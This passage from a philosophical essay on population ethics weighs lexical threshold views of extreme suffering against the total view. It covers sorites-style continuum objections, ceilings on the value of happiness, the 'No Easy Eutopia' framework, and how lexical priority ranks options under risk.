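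However, this reasoning supports Replacement less than it seems to. If a threshold exists, Replacement is false at only one of the 9,000 steps, so we would expect it to seem right nearly everywhere, as it does. The argument also needs every step to be true. Someone who was 99.99% sure of each step, and treated the steps as independent, would be only about 41% sure of all 9,000. Her confidence should be higher, because the same reason supports every step and so they aren't independent. But small doubts about each step can add up over a long chain.

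The other argument against trusting the case is that we can't imagine large numbers. If we could picture 10^18,000 people in discomfort, perhaps we would see that it is worse than one torture. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, answers that our failure to grasp how bad extreme suffering is may be as much of a problem. So we should be less confident in the verdict about specks, but we can't tell from these biases which way to correct it.

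### Accepting a sharp line

The most direct response is that Replacement is false at one point and the line is sharp. In a survey of possible views, Vinding attributes this position to the philosopher Justin Klocksiem, who draws the line between mere discomfort and genuine pain. On his view, pain grows gradually in intensity on both sides of the line, but how it compares with other bad things changes abruptly there.

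Vinding argues that most people already accept a threshold of this kind, because they would agree that no number of perfectly neutral experiences is as bad as a single slightly unpleasant one, even though the two may differ only a little. He suggests that the step from discomfort to genuine pain could be similar. If discomfort involves one brain circuit and genuine pain involves a second, then even slight activity in the second circuit is a change from nothing to something in a new dimension.

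The analogy with neutral experiences is helpful but not close enough. Neutral experiences add up to nothing because none of them is good or bad, whereas each discomfort is bad. A sharp threshold implies that 10^18,000 discomforts are together less bad than a single moment of suffering just past it.

Bergman tries to make the threshold less arbitrary. He thinks the happiness needed to offset suffering rises without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is at 5 on some physical measure of suffering, and that it takes 1/(5 − s) happy lives to offset suffering at level s. At level 4 it takes one happy life, at 4.9 it takes ten, and at 4.999999 it takes a million. At 5, no number is enough. The number needed is already enormous just below the threshold, so there is no sudden leap from a modest number to an infinite one.

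One reader pointed out a mistake in Bergman's argument, which he acknowledged. The happiness needed to outweigh suffering can grow without limit as the suffering intensifies and still be finite at every intensity. For example, it could equal the square of the intensity. That growth therefore doesn't make a threshold inevitable. The curve also doesn't remove the sharp step. Any sequence that starts above the threshold of 5 and ends below it has to cross it, and anyone who accepts the threshold has to say that the suffering of one person just above it is worse than the combined suffering of any number of people just below it.

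Bergman also argues that once we accept that offsetting some suffering takes more happy lives than we could write down, it is only a small further step to say that no finite number is enough. The same reader disagreed. Suppose an hour of cluster headache takes 10^50 happy lives to offset, perhaps the largest number of minds that could physically exist. If each level on a pain scale is ten times as bad as the one below, the headache is then fifty levels above a pain that one happy life could offset. We can just about imagine such a scale. But if the headache takes 10 to the power of 10^10 happy lives to offset, the scale needs ten billion levels. It would then be better to give everyone on Earth a headache at level 10,000,000,000 than to give one person a headache at level 10,000,000,010. So very large finite numbers already have strange implications, and an infinite one adds more.

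The objection that moved Bergman most concerns futures that differ only slightly in how much extreme suffering they contain. One commenter imagined seventy years of suffering above the threshold, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. In the alternative, the extreme suffering is an hour shorter, but all the later humans and pigs live with suffering just below the threshold. Few people who care about suffering could accept that the second future is better, but Bergman's view seems to imply this, because that future contains less of the suffering that takes priority.

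Bergman replied that suffering just short of the line may feel completely different from suffering past it, not "barely" different. But he admitted that if small physical changes always make small differences to how suffering feels, that would more or less disprove his claim that some suffering cannot be offset. He said he had moved noticeably, though not all the way, towards thinking he was wrong. The arguments about adding and about gambles had not had that effect on him, and for good reason, since they are about whether the view is consistent, while this one is about whether anyone should believe it.

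### Letting agony build up

Vinding uses a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz to avoid a sharp step in another way. Suppose that three seconds of torture are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second isn't. Now take a sequence that runs from a stubbed toe to one, two and then three seconds of torture. At every step, enough instances of the milder item are worse than one instance of the next. As Vinding points out, the threshold between stubbed toes and three seconds of torture is real, but it does not lie between any two neighbours in the sequence.

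Suppose a million stubbed toes are worse than one second of torture. Replacing each of the three seconds with a million stubbed toes should then make things worse each time, but on this view the result is better. So whether a million stubbed toes are worse than a second of torture must depend on whether the other two seconds are still there.

If the three seconds belong to three different people, this violates separability, because how we treat one victim would depend on whether two strangers are suffering elsewhere. The repeated additions in Mogensen's proof, which went from many tortured lives down to one, rule out this dependence. So anyone who accepts separability and completeness can't use Vinding's solution when the suffering is spread across different people.

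The solution is more plausible within one person's experience. The third second may be worse because the first two have worn her down, or because several kinds of torment are unbearable together though none is alone, as Vinding also suggests. But then the suffering itself has changed, and we can ask again whether a sharp line separates unbearable states from almost unbearable ones.

### A line that is vague or unknown

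Knutsson thinks critics are wrong to assume that a threshold must be sharp. Some people are bald and others aren't, but no single hair makes the difference. Similarly, some suffering may clearly be past the threshold and some clearly short of it, with borderline cases between them.

In the sorites paradox, if losing one hair never makes anyone bald, then someone who loses every hair one at a time never becomes bald. That is absurd, but most people still think baldness exists. The water sequence has the same structure, so a believer in a threshold can say that Replacement, like the principle about hairs, is tempting at every step but not true of the whole series.

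Bentham's Bulldog replies that it can't be vague whether something is infinitely bad. Defenders of the threshold can answer, as Knutsson does, that they never said extreme suffering was infinitely bad. Some of the worry remains, though. Little depends on whether a borderline man is bald, but in a borderline case of extreme suffering, we might have to choose between sparing one person and sparing a billion others who are almost as badly off. Saying that it is vague which choice is better doesn't help us choose.

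Vinding develops the idea with degrees of truth, which he takes from a 2021 paper by Knutsson. Suppose a hundred small steps lead from unbearable suffering down to mild discomfort, and it is true to degree 0.01 that the suffering at each step is worse than any amount of the suffering at the next. In the simplest of Vinding's models, these degrees add up. It is then true to degree 0.05 that suffering at one level is worse than any amount of suffering five steps below it, and true to degree 0.1 for ten steps. It is completely true that unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. Replacement is true to degree 0.99 at every step. One standard rule for combining degrees of truth subtracts the shortfall at each step from 1, so the claim that Replacement is true at all hundred steps has degree 0.

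This explains both why each step looks right and why the conclusion looks wrong. But we still have to say how a degree of truth of 0.01 should affect our choices. Should we spare one person the worse pain, or a billion people the slightly milder one? If a tiny degree of truth never affects the decision, we'll choose the billion at each step and reach Bentham's Bulldog's conclusion. Someone who, like Nebel, allows some options to be incomparable would face the same difficulty at whichever steps she considered incomparable.

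A believer in a threshold might instead say that the line is sharp but we don't know where it is. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that an ordinary migraine is past the line, and she ranks options first by the expected number of experiences past it. Then preventing one migraine is more important to her than any amount of happiness. Even a mild pain gets the priority she meant to reserve for torture, unless she is certain that it isn't past the line.

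### Several lines instead of one

If a single threshold seems arbitrary, several may seem more natural. Vinding describes a view with thresholds separating neutral experience, discomfort, genuine pain, and unbearable suffering. He finds it implausible that experiences which depend on different brain circuits must all lie on a single scale.

However, adding lines helps with the continuum objection only if we have independent reasons to think that experience changes in kind at those lines, because each new line is another place where Replacement is false. The extreme case is a line at every level of intensity, so that relieving the worst-off moment of experience always comes first. Vinding attributes views of this sort to Joseph Mendola and Richard Ryder. These views have the advantage of treating every step in the same way, but they imply that one person at 200 degrees is worse than any number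 at 199.99, and most people would find 9,000 such steps harder to accept than one.

### Making the mild pains count for less

Replacement would also fail if extra mild pains mattered less and less. If the first speck of dust has a badness of 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on, the total stays below 2 however many specks there are. Erik Carlson and Rabinowicz have discussed views of this kind. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the badness of a speck in your eye can't depend on whether people in distant galaxies have specks in theirs.

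Vinding replies that we may need two measures. When we compare specks with specks, each one adds the same amount, so a billion specks are a thousand times as bad as a million. Additional specks count for less only when we compare them with much more intense pain, because adding more instances of a pain makes things worse in a different way from making the pain more intense. In simple cases, this avoids the oddest results about distant galaxies. But most real choices involve both mild and severe pains, so we still have to know how much the thousandth speck adds to the total.

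### A ceiling on happiness

One reply to the continuum objection accepts every comparison in the sequence. In his answer to Ord, Knutsson imagines that the value of happiness can never exceed a million units. Happiness could then offset suffering with a badness of 500,000 units but never suffering with a badness of two million, even though nothing special happens to suffering at any point in between. A person who holds this view can agree that enough specks are worse than torture, and that each bath in the sequence is worse than the one before. She denies only that enough happiness could offset the uncomfortable baths however many there were, a premise the objection needs to connect the sequence with LTNU.

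The value of happiness can also approach its ceiling gradually. Suppose h units of happiness have a value of 1,000,000 × h/(h + 1,000,000). A million units are then worth 500,000, and a trillion are worth about 999,999. Each extra unit still makes the world better, but by less than the one before.

The problem arises when there is already a lot of happiness. In a world with a trillion units, any amount of further happiness would add less than one unit of value, so it couldn't make up for one additional pain with a badness of 1. That pain could be a headache, so this gradual ceiling doesn't single out torture any more than the simplest ceiling does.

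Another objection concerns how happiness is distributed. Suppose one person could have a googol (10^100) units of happiness and another 999,999, or both could have a million. The first option seems better, as the second person loses only one unit. If the value of total happiness stops rising at a million units, the two options are equally good. On the gradual version the first is better, but almost a googol extra units of happiness add only about 333,000 units of value. A defender may accept this because she thinks that more bliss hardly matters beyond some point, but then she can't say that she is simply adding up everyone's happiness.

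### A finite weight that is large enough

Someone persuaded by the continuum objection can still keep much of what makes a threshold attractive. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* describes a view on which no physically possible amount of milder suffering would be worse than a single instance of the most extreme suffering. This view requires only a very large finite weight, so the water sequence can still run to its end, though it ends with more people than the universe could contain.

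If there is a threshold, no amount of happiness can offset suffering beyond it, whatever the size of the population. A finite weight rules out offsetting only as long as the weight is greater than the happiness available. One of Bergman's commenters suggested that a second of cluster headache might take trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to offset, but was wrong that this would have all the same practical implications as a threshold. If it takes 10^20 happy lives to offset one tortured life, no population that has existed so far comes close, but a future of 10^28 happy people could offset a hundred million tortured lives.

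## Would a small pocket of torture make a vast flourishing future bad overall?

The size of a future matters a great deal on some views of suffering and not at all on others. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people. Suppose that this many people live, each with a welfare of +100, and that a million more live tortured lives at −1,000,000 each. Would it be better if none of these people, happy or tortured, ever lived?

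An expected number of future people isn't a prediction of how many there will be. If there were a one-in-a-million chance of 10^34 future people, and otherwise almost none, the expected number would also be 10^28. The example ignores this uncertainty and treats 10^28 as the actual number to show where the theories of value differ.

### The same future on each view

On the total view, the happy lives are worth 10^30 points and the tortured lives take away 10^12. The torture reduces this future's value by a billionth of a billionth. To bring the total down to zero, we would have to give suffering 10^18 times as much weight. But the loss is still large in absolute terms, since it equals the value of ten billion happy lives, more than the number of people alive now. Someone who holds the total view should therefore care a great deal about preventing the million tortured lives, but she denies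 that they make the future bad.

Even if it takes 10^20 happy lives to offset one tortured life, a future with 10^28 happy lives and a million tortured ones would be good overall, because only 1% of the happy lives would be needed to offset the torture.

LTNU implies that the future is worse than none, and would imply the same with a single victim.

Mogensen's weaker version, with m at ten billion, doesn't settle whether a million victims would make the future worse than no future at all. It implies that ten billion would, which is about one tortured life for every 10^18 happy ones. That rate is so low that if each of the roughly hundred billion people who have lived so far had faced a one in 10^18 risk of a tortured life, the chance of even one such life would have been about one in ten million.

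If the threshold also applies to animals, ten billion looks smaller still. Mogensen cites a study of broilers, chickens raised for meat, which found that about 3.3% were almost unable to walk shortly before slaughter. American farms produced nearly nine billion broilers in 2007. At that rate, about 300 million of them would have been in this condition, and one country would reach ten billion such birds in 34 years. But probably not many of these birds had tortured lives. Mogensen reports that the economists Norwood and Lusk think broilers' lives are worth living on average, unlike those of caged laying hens, veal calves and most pigs. He suspects that if they are wrong about broilers, they aren't far wrong, and a typical broiler's life is only barely bad. The example therefore shows only that a species farmed in such numbers could take us past ten billion quickly if a small minority had tortured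 lives, not that we have already passed it.

Lexical total utilitarianism compares what is deep and important in people's lives before anything trivial, so its verdict depends on what the +100 consists of. Suppose the happy people merely have pleasant lives, at (0, 100), where the first number measures what is deep and the second what is trivial, and a tortured life is (−1, 0). The future then adds up to (−1,000,000, 10^30), which is worse than nothing. But if a million of the 10^28 people have excellent lives at (1, 0) instead, they bring the first total to zero, and everyone else's pleasure makes the future good.

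| View | This future compared with none | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Better | More than 10^24 tortured lives |
| 10^20 happy lives offset one tortured life | Better | More than 100 million tortured lives |
| LTNU | Worse | No tortured lives at all |
| Weaker LTNU, with m at ten billion | No verdict | Ten billion tortured lives make it worse |
| Lexical total utilitarianism, merely pleasant lives | Worse | A million excellent lives |

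### Proportions and absolute numbers

Mogensen expects most people to believe that human extinction would be regrettable if the future would go well enough for a high enough proportion of the people in it. Someone who believes this would still regret extinction despite the million victims, who are one in 10^22 of the population. But under LTNU, the absolute number of tortured lives matters. However low the risk per person, a large enough population will probably include a tortured life.

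Another possible future is small, with 99 happy people and one tortured person. If you were going to live one life from either future, with an equal chance of each life in it, you would surely choose the vast one, because the risk of a tortured life is practically nothing there and 1% in the small one. But a believer in the threshold who ranks futures first by how many tortured lives they contain has to say that the small future is better, since it has one victim instead of a million.

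She can reply that the odds don't help the million, whose lives are just as terrible however many other people are happy. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the happy people's lives have enough value of their own to offset the terrible ones. People who hold the total view agree that happy strangers don't make a victim's life any less bad. They think the strangers' lives are good and that this goodness counts too. Her reply is a bigger problem for someone who cares about proportions for their own sake, because separability would be false if the badness of a tortured life depended on how rare such lives were.

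### How hard is it to reach a great future?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how likely humanity is to achieve most of what it could, assuming it survives. They assign extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future in between has value *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, which means it is better than a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

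Their central example is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with minimal suffering among animals and non-biological beings. Although this sounds at least mostly great, it achieves almost none of the best feasible value if value is proportional to the resources that people put to good use. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of that value. On such a view, a civilisation that falls short of being mostly great usually does so because it is too small or uses its resources inefficiently, and a pocket of torture makes hardly any difference.

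Views of this kind imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this fanatical, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether value might instead have an upper bound. If it does, a pocket of torture matters much more, but how much more depends on when we apply the bound.

Suppose the value of x units is x/(1 + |x|), which is always between −1 and 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad. If we score goods and bads *separately* and then add the scores, the mixed future is worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the pure one 0.83. If we score them *jointly*, by subtracting the bad from the good before we apply the formula, the mixed future has 9 net units, worth 0.90, and is better than the pure one.

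### One star system's worth of bads

Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate scoring is the more natural method. They imagine a civilisation that has spread to all 10^22 reachable stars and uses one part in 10^22 of its resources, about one star system's worth, for bad things. If goods and bads count symmetrically, and a common-sense utopia around a single star gets at least halfway to the upper bound, then one star system's worth of bads gets at least halfway to the lower bound. Even if the goods are worth almost exactly 1, the whole future is worth no more than about 0.5 and is not mostly great.

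This is a demanding standard, but the million victims come nowhere near it. If the common-sense utopia lasts a million years and people live for a hundred years, it contains 10^15 lives, worth 10^17 points at +100 each. If we set the scale so that 10^17 points score 0.5, the 10^28 happy people score almost exactly 1, and the million tortured lives lower the score by only about 0.00001. Bringing the score down to 0.5 would take a hundred billion tortured lives, or one for every 10^17 happy lives.

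Calling a future "not mostly great" is also a much weaker claim than calling it "worse than nothing". A future that scores just below 0.5 is still about as good as a fifty-fifty chance of the best feasible future, and a common-sense utopia scores no higher. With symmetrical scoring, a future's value falls below zero only if the bads outweigh the goods, as on the total view. Even if 40% of the stars were home to hells and 60% to equally intense paradises, the future would be worth very slightly more than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that torture on a tiny scale could rule out most of the value we might have achieved, not that it would be better if nobody lived.

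The same is true of their other model, in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is about 0.02. One low factor can destroy nearly all the value, and torture might do this if freedom from suffering were one of the factors. But the product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative, so this model can't represent a future worse than no future at all.

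### A ceiling on happiness and no floor under suffering

Under symmetrical scoring, if a world already contains so much suffering that its score is close to −1, adding vastly more barely lowers the score, so a small amount of happiness could justify the addition. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this unacceptable. On the scale above, adding another 10^24 tortured lives together with one common-sense utopia would improve a world of 10^24 tortured lives and nothing else. The extra torture would lower the score by less than a trillionth of a point, and the utopia would raise it by half a point.

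They therefore doubt that there is any meaningful limit to how bad a future can be. They say that scoring happiness and suffering separately, with no limit on suffering, is perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view. But if happiness can add only so much value while suffering can take away any amount, enough suffering outweighs any utopia. Suppose the happy lives can never be worth more than one point, and each tortured life takes away a fixed amount on the same scale, so that a hundred billion of them take away one point. A future with more than a hundred billion tortured lives is then worse than nothing, no matter how many happy people it contains or how happy they are.

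This is very close to the weaker version of LTNU, with m at a hundred billion instead of ten billion. So a plausible attempt to avoid fanaticism about happiness can lead to a veto without any claim that torture is special. But unlike LTNU, a ceiling also stops happiness from offsetting enough mild suffering. A hundred million billion barely bad lives at −1 each would also take away a whole point. This is a stronger form of the outweighing premise, because the same number of barely bad lives is enough to outweigh any amount of happiness.

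Another difficulty is what the ceiling applies to. If it limits the value of the whole universe, and there are many civilisations elsewhere, humanity can add only a small part of the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a value function with a ceiling is close to a straight line over such small changes, so on this view the value humanity adds is roughly proportional to the resources it uses.

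They don't mention that the line for happiness may be much less steep than the line for suffering. If other civilisations have nearly reached the ceiling and suffering has no floor, an extra unit of suffering could count for 10^18 times as much as an extra unit of happiness, which is exactly the weight at which our future of 10^28 people has zero value. If the aliens were even happier, the million victims would make our future worse than no future. Whether humanity's future was good would depend on people we could never affect, so separability would be false. Capping the difference that humanity makes avoids this problem. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such a view can rank one option above another even when the second gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value for the universe, and a better chance of reaching some.

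### Subtracting the bad from the good first

Under joint scoring, a small pocket of torture barely lowers the score of an otherwise good future. The million victims reduce the total from 10^30 points to slightly less than 10^30, which still scores almost exactly 1. Even a large amount of torture barely lowers the score if there is enough happiness to outweigh it.

The results are strange when happiness and suffering nearly balance. A future with 10^28 happy lives and 10^24 tortured ones is worth exactly as much as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia of 10^15 happy people raises the score to 0.5, and a little more happiness makes the future mostly great, though it still contains 10^24 tortured lives. Adding a hundred billion tortured lives instead lowers the score to −0.5. Both changes involve a tiny fraction of the people who exist.

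Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale-tipping" and find it implausible, for good reason. It seems that a change around one star shouldn't decide whether a future is nearly ideal or no better than extinction. Someone who believes in the threshold will add that the score of 0.5 was already absurd.

Joint scoring can also produce a very pessimistic view when there is uncertainty. In one of the essay's examples, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000, because the scoring caps the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering. A chance of about one in 10,000 of the worst future then cancels a near certainty of the best. In this example, the risk of a very bad future matters far more than a small pocket of torture inside a good one.

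### Why the framework leaves out LTNU

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, including continuity. They explain in a note that they mostly set other views aside, though not because they think them unreasonable. Their conclusions about which views make a great future hard to reach therefore don't cover strictly lexical views.

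On a scale where a torture-free utopia is worth 1 and extinction 0, no finite number is low enough to represent a lexical view of our future with a million torture victims. Suppose we set that future at −1,000,000,000. A gamble with a one-in-two-billion chance of it, and the utopia otherwise, is then worth about 0.5, so better than extinction. But a proponent who rejects continuity, as Bergman does, thinks the gamble is worse than extinction. The same conflict arises for any lower number if we make the chance correspondingly smaller.

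The scale may also fail. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, assuming that this future is better than extinction. If every long future contains at least one tortured life, LTNU implies that even the best feasible one could be worse than extinction. The scale would then give higher numbers to worse outcomes.

However, some views that aren't strictly lexical still imply that one tortured life makes a future worse than no future at all. The earlier scoring rule, which subtracts three points for each tortured life and caps everything else at one point, satisfies all four conditions. It resembles the kind of view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find least implausible, since it limits how much happiness can add but not how much torture can subtract. Most people would think three points far too many, but that objection is only about the size of the penalty.

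### Surely a paradise with a small hell is better than nothing?

The obvious objection to the veto is that it gives the wrong answer in our example, where the future is a paradise for all but one person in 10^22. If a single tortured life is enough to trigger the veto, the objection becomes stronger when we replace the million victims with one. It seems incredible that 10^28 wonderful lives would be worth less than an empty universe because one person among them has a terrible life.

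The implications are even harder to accept when we compare the paradise with milder misery. LTNU by itself compares tortured lives only with good ones, but the principles in Mogensen's proof imply more. Let Y be the 10^28 happy people, and start with a world that contains nothing but n barely bad lives, where n can be any number. By the outweighing premise, adding Y along with some further number k of barely bad lives makes that world worse:

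n[barely bad] ≻ Y + (n + k)[barely bad]

One tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives, including n + k of them. Separability lets us add Y to both sides of that comparison:

Y + (n + k)[barely bad] ≻ Y + [tortured]

By transitivity, n[barely bad] ≻ Y + [tortured]. So a world of 10^40 people whose lives are all not quite worth living is better than the paradise with one tortured person. Anyone who accepts LTNU because of the proof has to accept this too. Someone who accepts LTNU for other reasons could instead say that the two worlds are incomparable.

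Gustafsson has a similar case about pain rather than whole lives, reprinted in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. In one outcome, everyone has a century of pure bliss, and then one person feels the briefest and least severe pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain that falls just short of severe. A lexical view about moments of pain implies that the second outcome is better, however many people there are. Mogensen's LTNU doesn't, because a century of bliss followed by a brief pain is an excellent life. But we could change the case so that in the first outcome one person's whole life falls just below the threshold while everyone else still has a blissful life, and in the second everyone's life falls just above it. Someone who ranks futures first by their number of tortured lives would then have to choose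 universal misery over near-universal bliss.

Vinding replies that a threshold needn't be sharp, so there may be no pain that is only just severe. This answers the case as Gustafsson describes it, but it doesn't help with the comparison between the paradise and the barely bad lives, because a life of torture is clearly far worse than one that is almost worth living.

### Comparing the rivals' implications

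Vinding also argues that the alternatives are worse. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions*, he considers an objection related to, but different from, the one about our future. It compares a "near-perfect paradise", where a great many extremely happy people each experience one slight bad, with a "small hell", where far fewer people all have lives that are as bad as possible. If only bads count, and many slight ones can add up to more than a few terrible ones, the small hell is better than the paradise.

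This objection doesn't apply to LTNU, which implies that the paradise is better than nothing as long as its lives are worth living, and that the hell is worse. Vinding uses the objection to argue for giving extreme suffering lexical priority. Such priority does avoid the conclusion, but so does the total view, because it counts the bliss. The case is a reason to reject views that ignore happiness and add up pinpricks, but not a reason to choose LTNU over a view on which happiness can offset torture.

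His counter-case is more relevant. He imagines a vast population whose members feel 100 units of pleasure, the maximum possible, for their entire lives except for a brief moment at 99. On the total view, it would be good to create a smaller population with maximally hellish lives if this raised everyone else to 100 in that moment. Suppose there are 10^28 blissful people and each gains a millionth of a point of lifetime welfare. The gains add up to 10^22 points, enough to offset ten quadrillion tortured lives at −1,000,000 points each. Nobody in the original population was suffering or would have missed the extra pleasure.

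Vinding thinks this is far more repugnant than the conclusions that follow from adding up slight bads, and many readers will agree. It is also a serious problem for views that give suffering a finite extra weight. If suffering counts a trillion times as heavily, the same gains still justify creating ten thousand tortured lives, and a larger population would justify more. The case relies partly on our reluctance to create victims for other people's benefit, as the Omelas story does, but the total view also implies that the world with the hell would be better even if nobody had chosen to create it.

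Vinding's cases in his reply to Gustafsson are less persuasive. One compares two outcomes. In the first, everyone spends a century in a neutral state. In the second, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of correspondingly intense pleasure and one extra tiny pleasure. On the total view, the second outcome is better if the population is large enough, because the tiny pleasures together outweigh one person's century of torture. Vinding argues that most people would choose the neutral state for themselves. He cites an informal survey in which about 45% of 99 respondents said they wouldn't endure a minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years.

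But the survey asked about happy years in general, whereas the case requires pleasure as intense as torture, which may be beyond anything we can imagine. Gustafsson makes a similar point about a milder version with tiny pleasures and pains. He says that if the pleasures match the pains, a greater number of pleasures should outweigh the pains, and that people who disagree are probably imagining pleasures that are too weak. Vinding objects that this assumes what a negative utilitarian denies. That's fair, but his own case also depends on the reader not imagining pleasure strong enough to make up for the pain. The case of the blissful population avoids this problem because the victims get none of the benefits.

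We can reject creating hells to improve a paradise slightly without condemning a paradise for one victim. On lexical total utilitarianism, a slight increase in pleasure belongs to the second number and can't offset a tortured life, so creating the hell makes things worse. Yet if the 10^28 people have excellent lives, with freedom, love and meaning, their paradise is very good despite its million victims. Separate scoring with a ceiling on happiness gives the same answers in these cases, because the blissful population is already so near the ceiling that extra pleasure adds almost no value, and a million victims are too few to cancel the paradise.

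Both theories have drawbacks. If the value of happiness has a ceiling, enough mild suffering can also make a paradise bad overall. Lexical total utilitarianism implies that a million excellent lives can make up for a million tortured ones, even if everyone else is only comfortable. Someone who believes that nothing could make up for the tortured lives will reject this. But she can't support her objection by pointing to the hells that the total view would have us create, because lexical total utilitarianism also implies that we shouldn't create them.

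## What does the view recommend when every option risks torture?

So far we have compared futures whose contents we knew, but nobody who chooses a policy or a career knows exactly what will follow. Building a road, having a child and staying at home all day each carry some chance, however small, that somebody will live a tortured life who otherwise wouldn't have. If the threshold ruled out every option that risks extreme suffering, it would rule out all of them, and someone who accepts the view would have no reason to choose one over another.

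### From a veto to a ranking

A filter that only checks whether an option leads to torture would also be too crude. Suppose one policy will lead to a million tortured lives, and another will lead to the same million and ten billion more. LTNU implies that both futures are worse than no future, but that doesn't help us choose between the policies if we can't choose to have no future. The second policy is plainly worse, as the principle Mogensen relies on explains. Adding a life not worth living always makes an outcome worse, according to that principle, so a believer in LTNU has to count tortured lives.

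When every option risks torture, the choice also depends on how likely the torture is. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the patient, but they carry a 20%, 1% and one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a fatal reaction. If death counted as infinitely bad, all three drugs would be equally bad. Smith instead gives each outcome a list of numbers, with −1 in the first position for a fatal reaction, and takes the probability-weighted average of each number separately. The first numbers for the drugs average −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor should choose the safest drug.

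Extending the view this way is principled. Smith points out that if someone rejects continuity but keeps the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, we can represent her preferences by averages of this kind. If she believes in the threshold, she ranks options first by the expected number of tortured lives and then by the expected sum of everything else, which is the ranking that protected her from ordinary money pumps.

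| Policy | Expected tortured lives | Expected sum of everything else | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 10^30 | 3 |
| B | 999,999 | 10^12 | 1 |
| C | 999,999 | 10^6 | 2 |

The veto rules out all three policies. The ranking puts B first because it has one fewer expected victim than A, although A has 10^18 times as much happiness. Happiness affects only the choice between B and C, which have equal numbers of victims, and such exact ties must be very rare in real choices. Ordinary pain also matters only in ties. LTNU gives happiness value and lets it offset a headache or a bereavement, but in practice expected extreme suffering decides nearly every choice.

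### A tiny chance against a trillion blissful lives

In an online exchange with Vinding, MacAskill objected that this kind of priority leads to absurd choices. Suppose you can either remove a one-in-a-trillion-trillion-trillion chance that someone will live a life of suffering, or guarantee a trillion lives of bliss. If the life of suffering is past the threshold, anyone who accepts the priority has to remove the chance. A person who thinks it takes 10^20 happy lives to offset one tortured life would choose the bliss, because she considers the chance only as bad as losing a tiny fraction of one happy life.

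Vinding replied that the example combines a question about which outcomes are better with a separate puzzle about tiny probabilities. He would rather ask whether it is better to prevent one lifetime of the most extreme torture for certain or to create a trillion trillion trillion trillion blissful lives. The two versions match because, if we faced MacAskill's choice a trillion trillion trillion times and always removed the chance of torture, we would prevent one tortured life on average and give up the same number of blissful lives as in Vinding's version. Vinding thinks preventing the torture is better, and anyone who accepts LTNU should agree.

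So someone who accepts the view and finds MacAskill's case absurd has to explain how a choice can be wrong each time if it would be right to make it every time. She might reply that making the choice once would almost certainly give up a trillion blissful lives and prevent nothing.

Tiny probabilities cause trouble for the total view too. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* notes that the best-supported versions of utilitarianism are "reckless" about creating good lives. Roughly, they recommend giving up a sure good for a minute chance of a vastly greater one. But on the total view, the possible good must grow as its chance shrinks, whereas the lexical ranking recommends giving up any sure good, however large, to avoid even the smallest chance of a single victim.

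The objection also applies to ordinary life. One of Bergman's commenters pointed out that on his view, someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream should first work out which choice minimises her expected extreme suffering. She should consider which tastes nicer only if the expected suffering is exactly equal.

A defender can reply that the risks are usually equal as far as she can tell. She has no evidence that either flavour of ice cream is more likely to lead to agony, so she can choose the one she likes. This reply fails once she learns of a difference. If the chocolate is across a busy road, crossing adds a tiny chance of a crippling accident, and on her view no amount of pleasure from ice cream could justify that. Knutsson has argued, in a different context, that someone who wanted only to minimise the suffering in her life might still have good reason to listen to music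 and pursue hobbies. A believer in the threshold could defend ice cream in the same way, but she would then be eating it because it makes her more resilient, and most people think that enjoying it is reason enough.

The same commenter combined risk with the objection about small differences in suffering. The argument starts with the worst suffering that happiness can offset, together with enough good lives to offset it. Each step raises the chance that the suffering is instead just past the threshold by 0.1 percentage points, and in return makes the good lives far better. Each step seems to be an improvement. After a thousand steps, the worse suffering is certain. If every step is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the final outcome is better than the first, which was better than nothing. So enough happiness can offset suffering past the threshold after all.

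Bergman suggested that suffering just past the line might feel completely different from suffering just short of it, with no small steps between them. This doesn't help here, because the probability of one rather than the other can still change by as little as we like. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, uses small changes in probability to prove general results. Arrhenius had shown that no ranking of populations satisfies certain short lists of attractive conditions, but his theorems assume that a finite number of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare, which lexical views can deny. Thornley replaces slight losses of welfare with slight increases in the risk of a loss, so lexical views can't avoid his results by denying that assumption.

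Someone who holds the view and ranks outcomes by expected extreme suffering will reject all thousand steps. This treats the steps more uniformly than drawing a sharp line at one of them. But she must then accept that no improvement in other people's lives, however great, is worth a 0.1% higher risk that one person suffers slightly more.

### Huemer's three options

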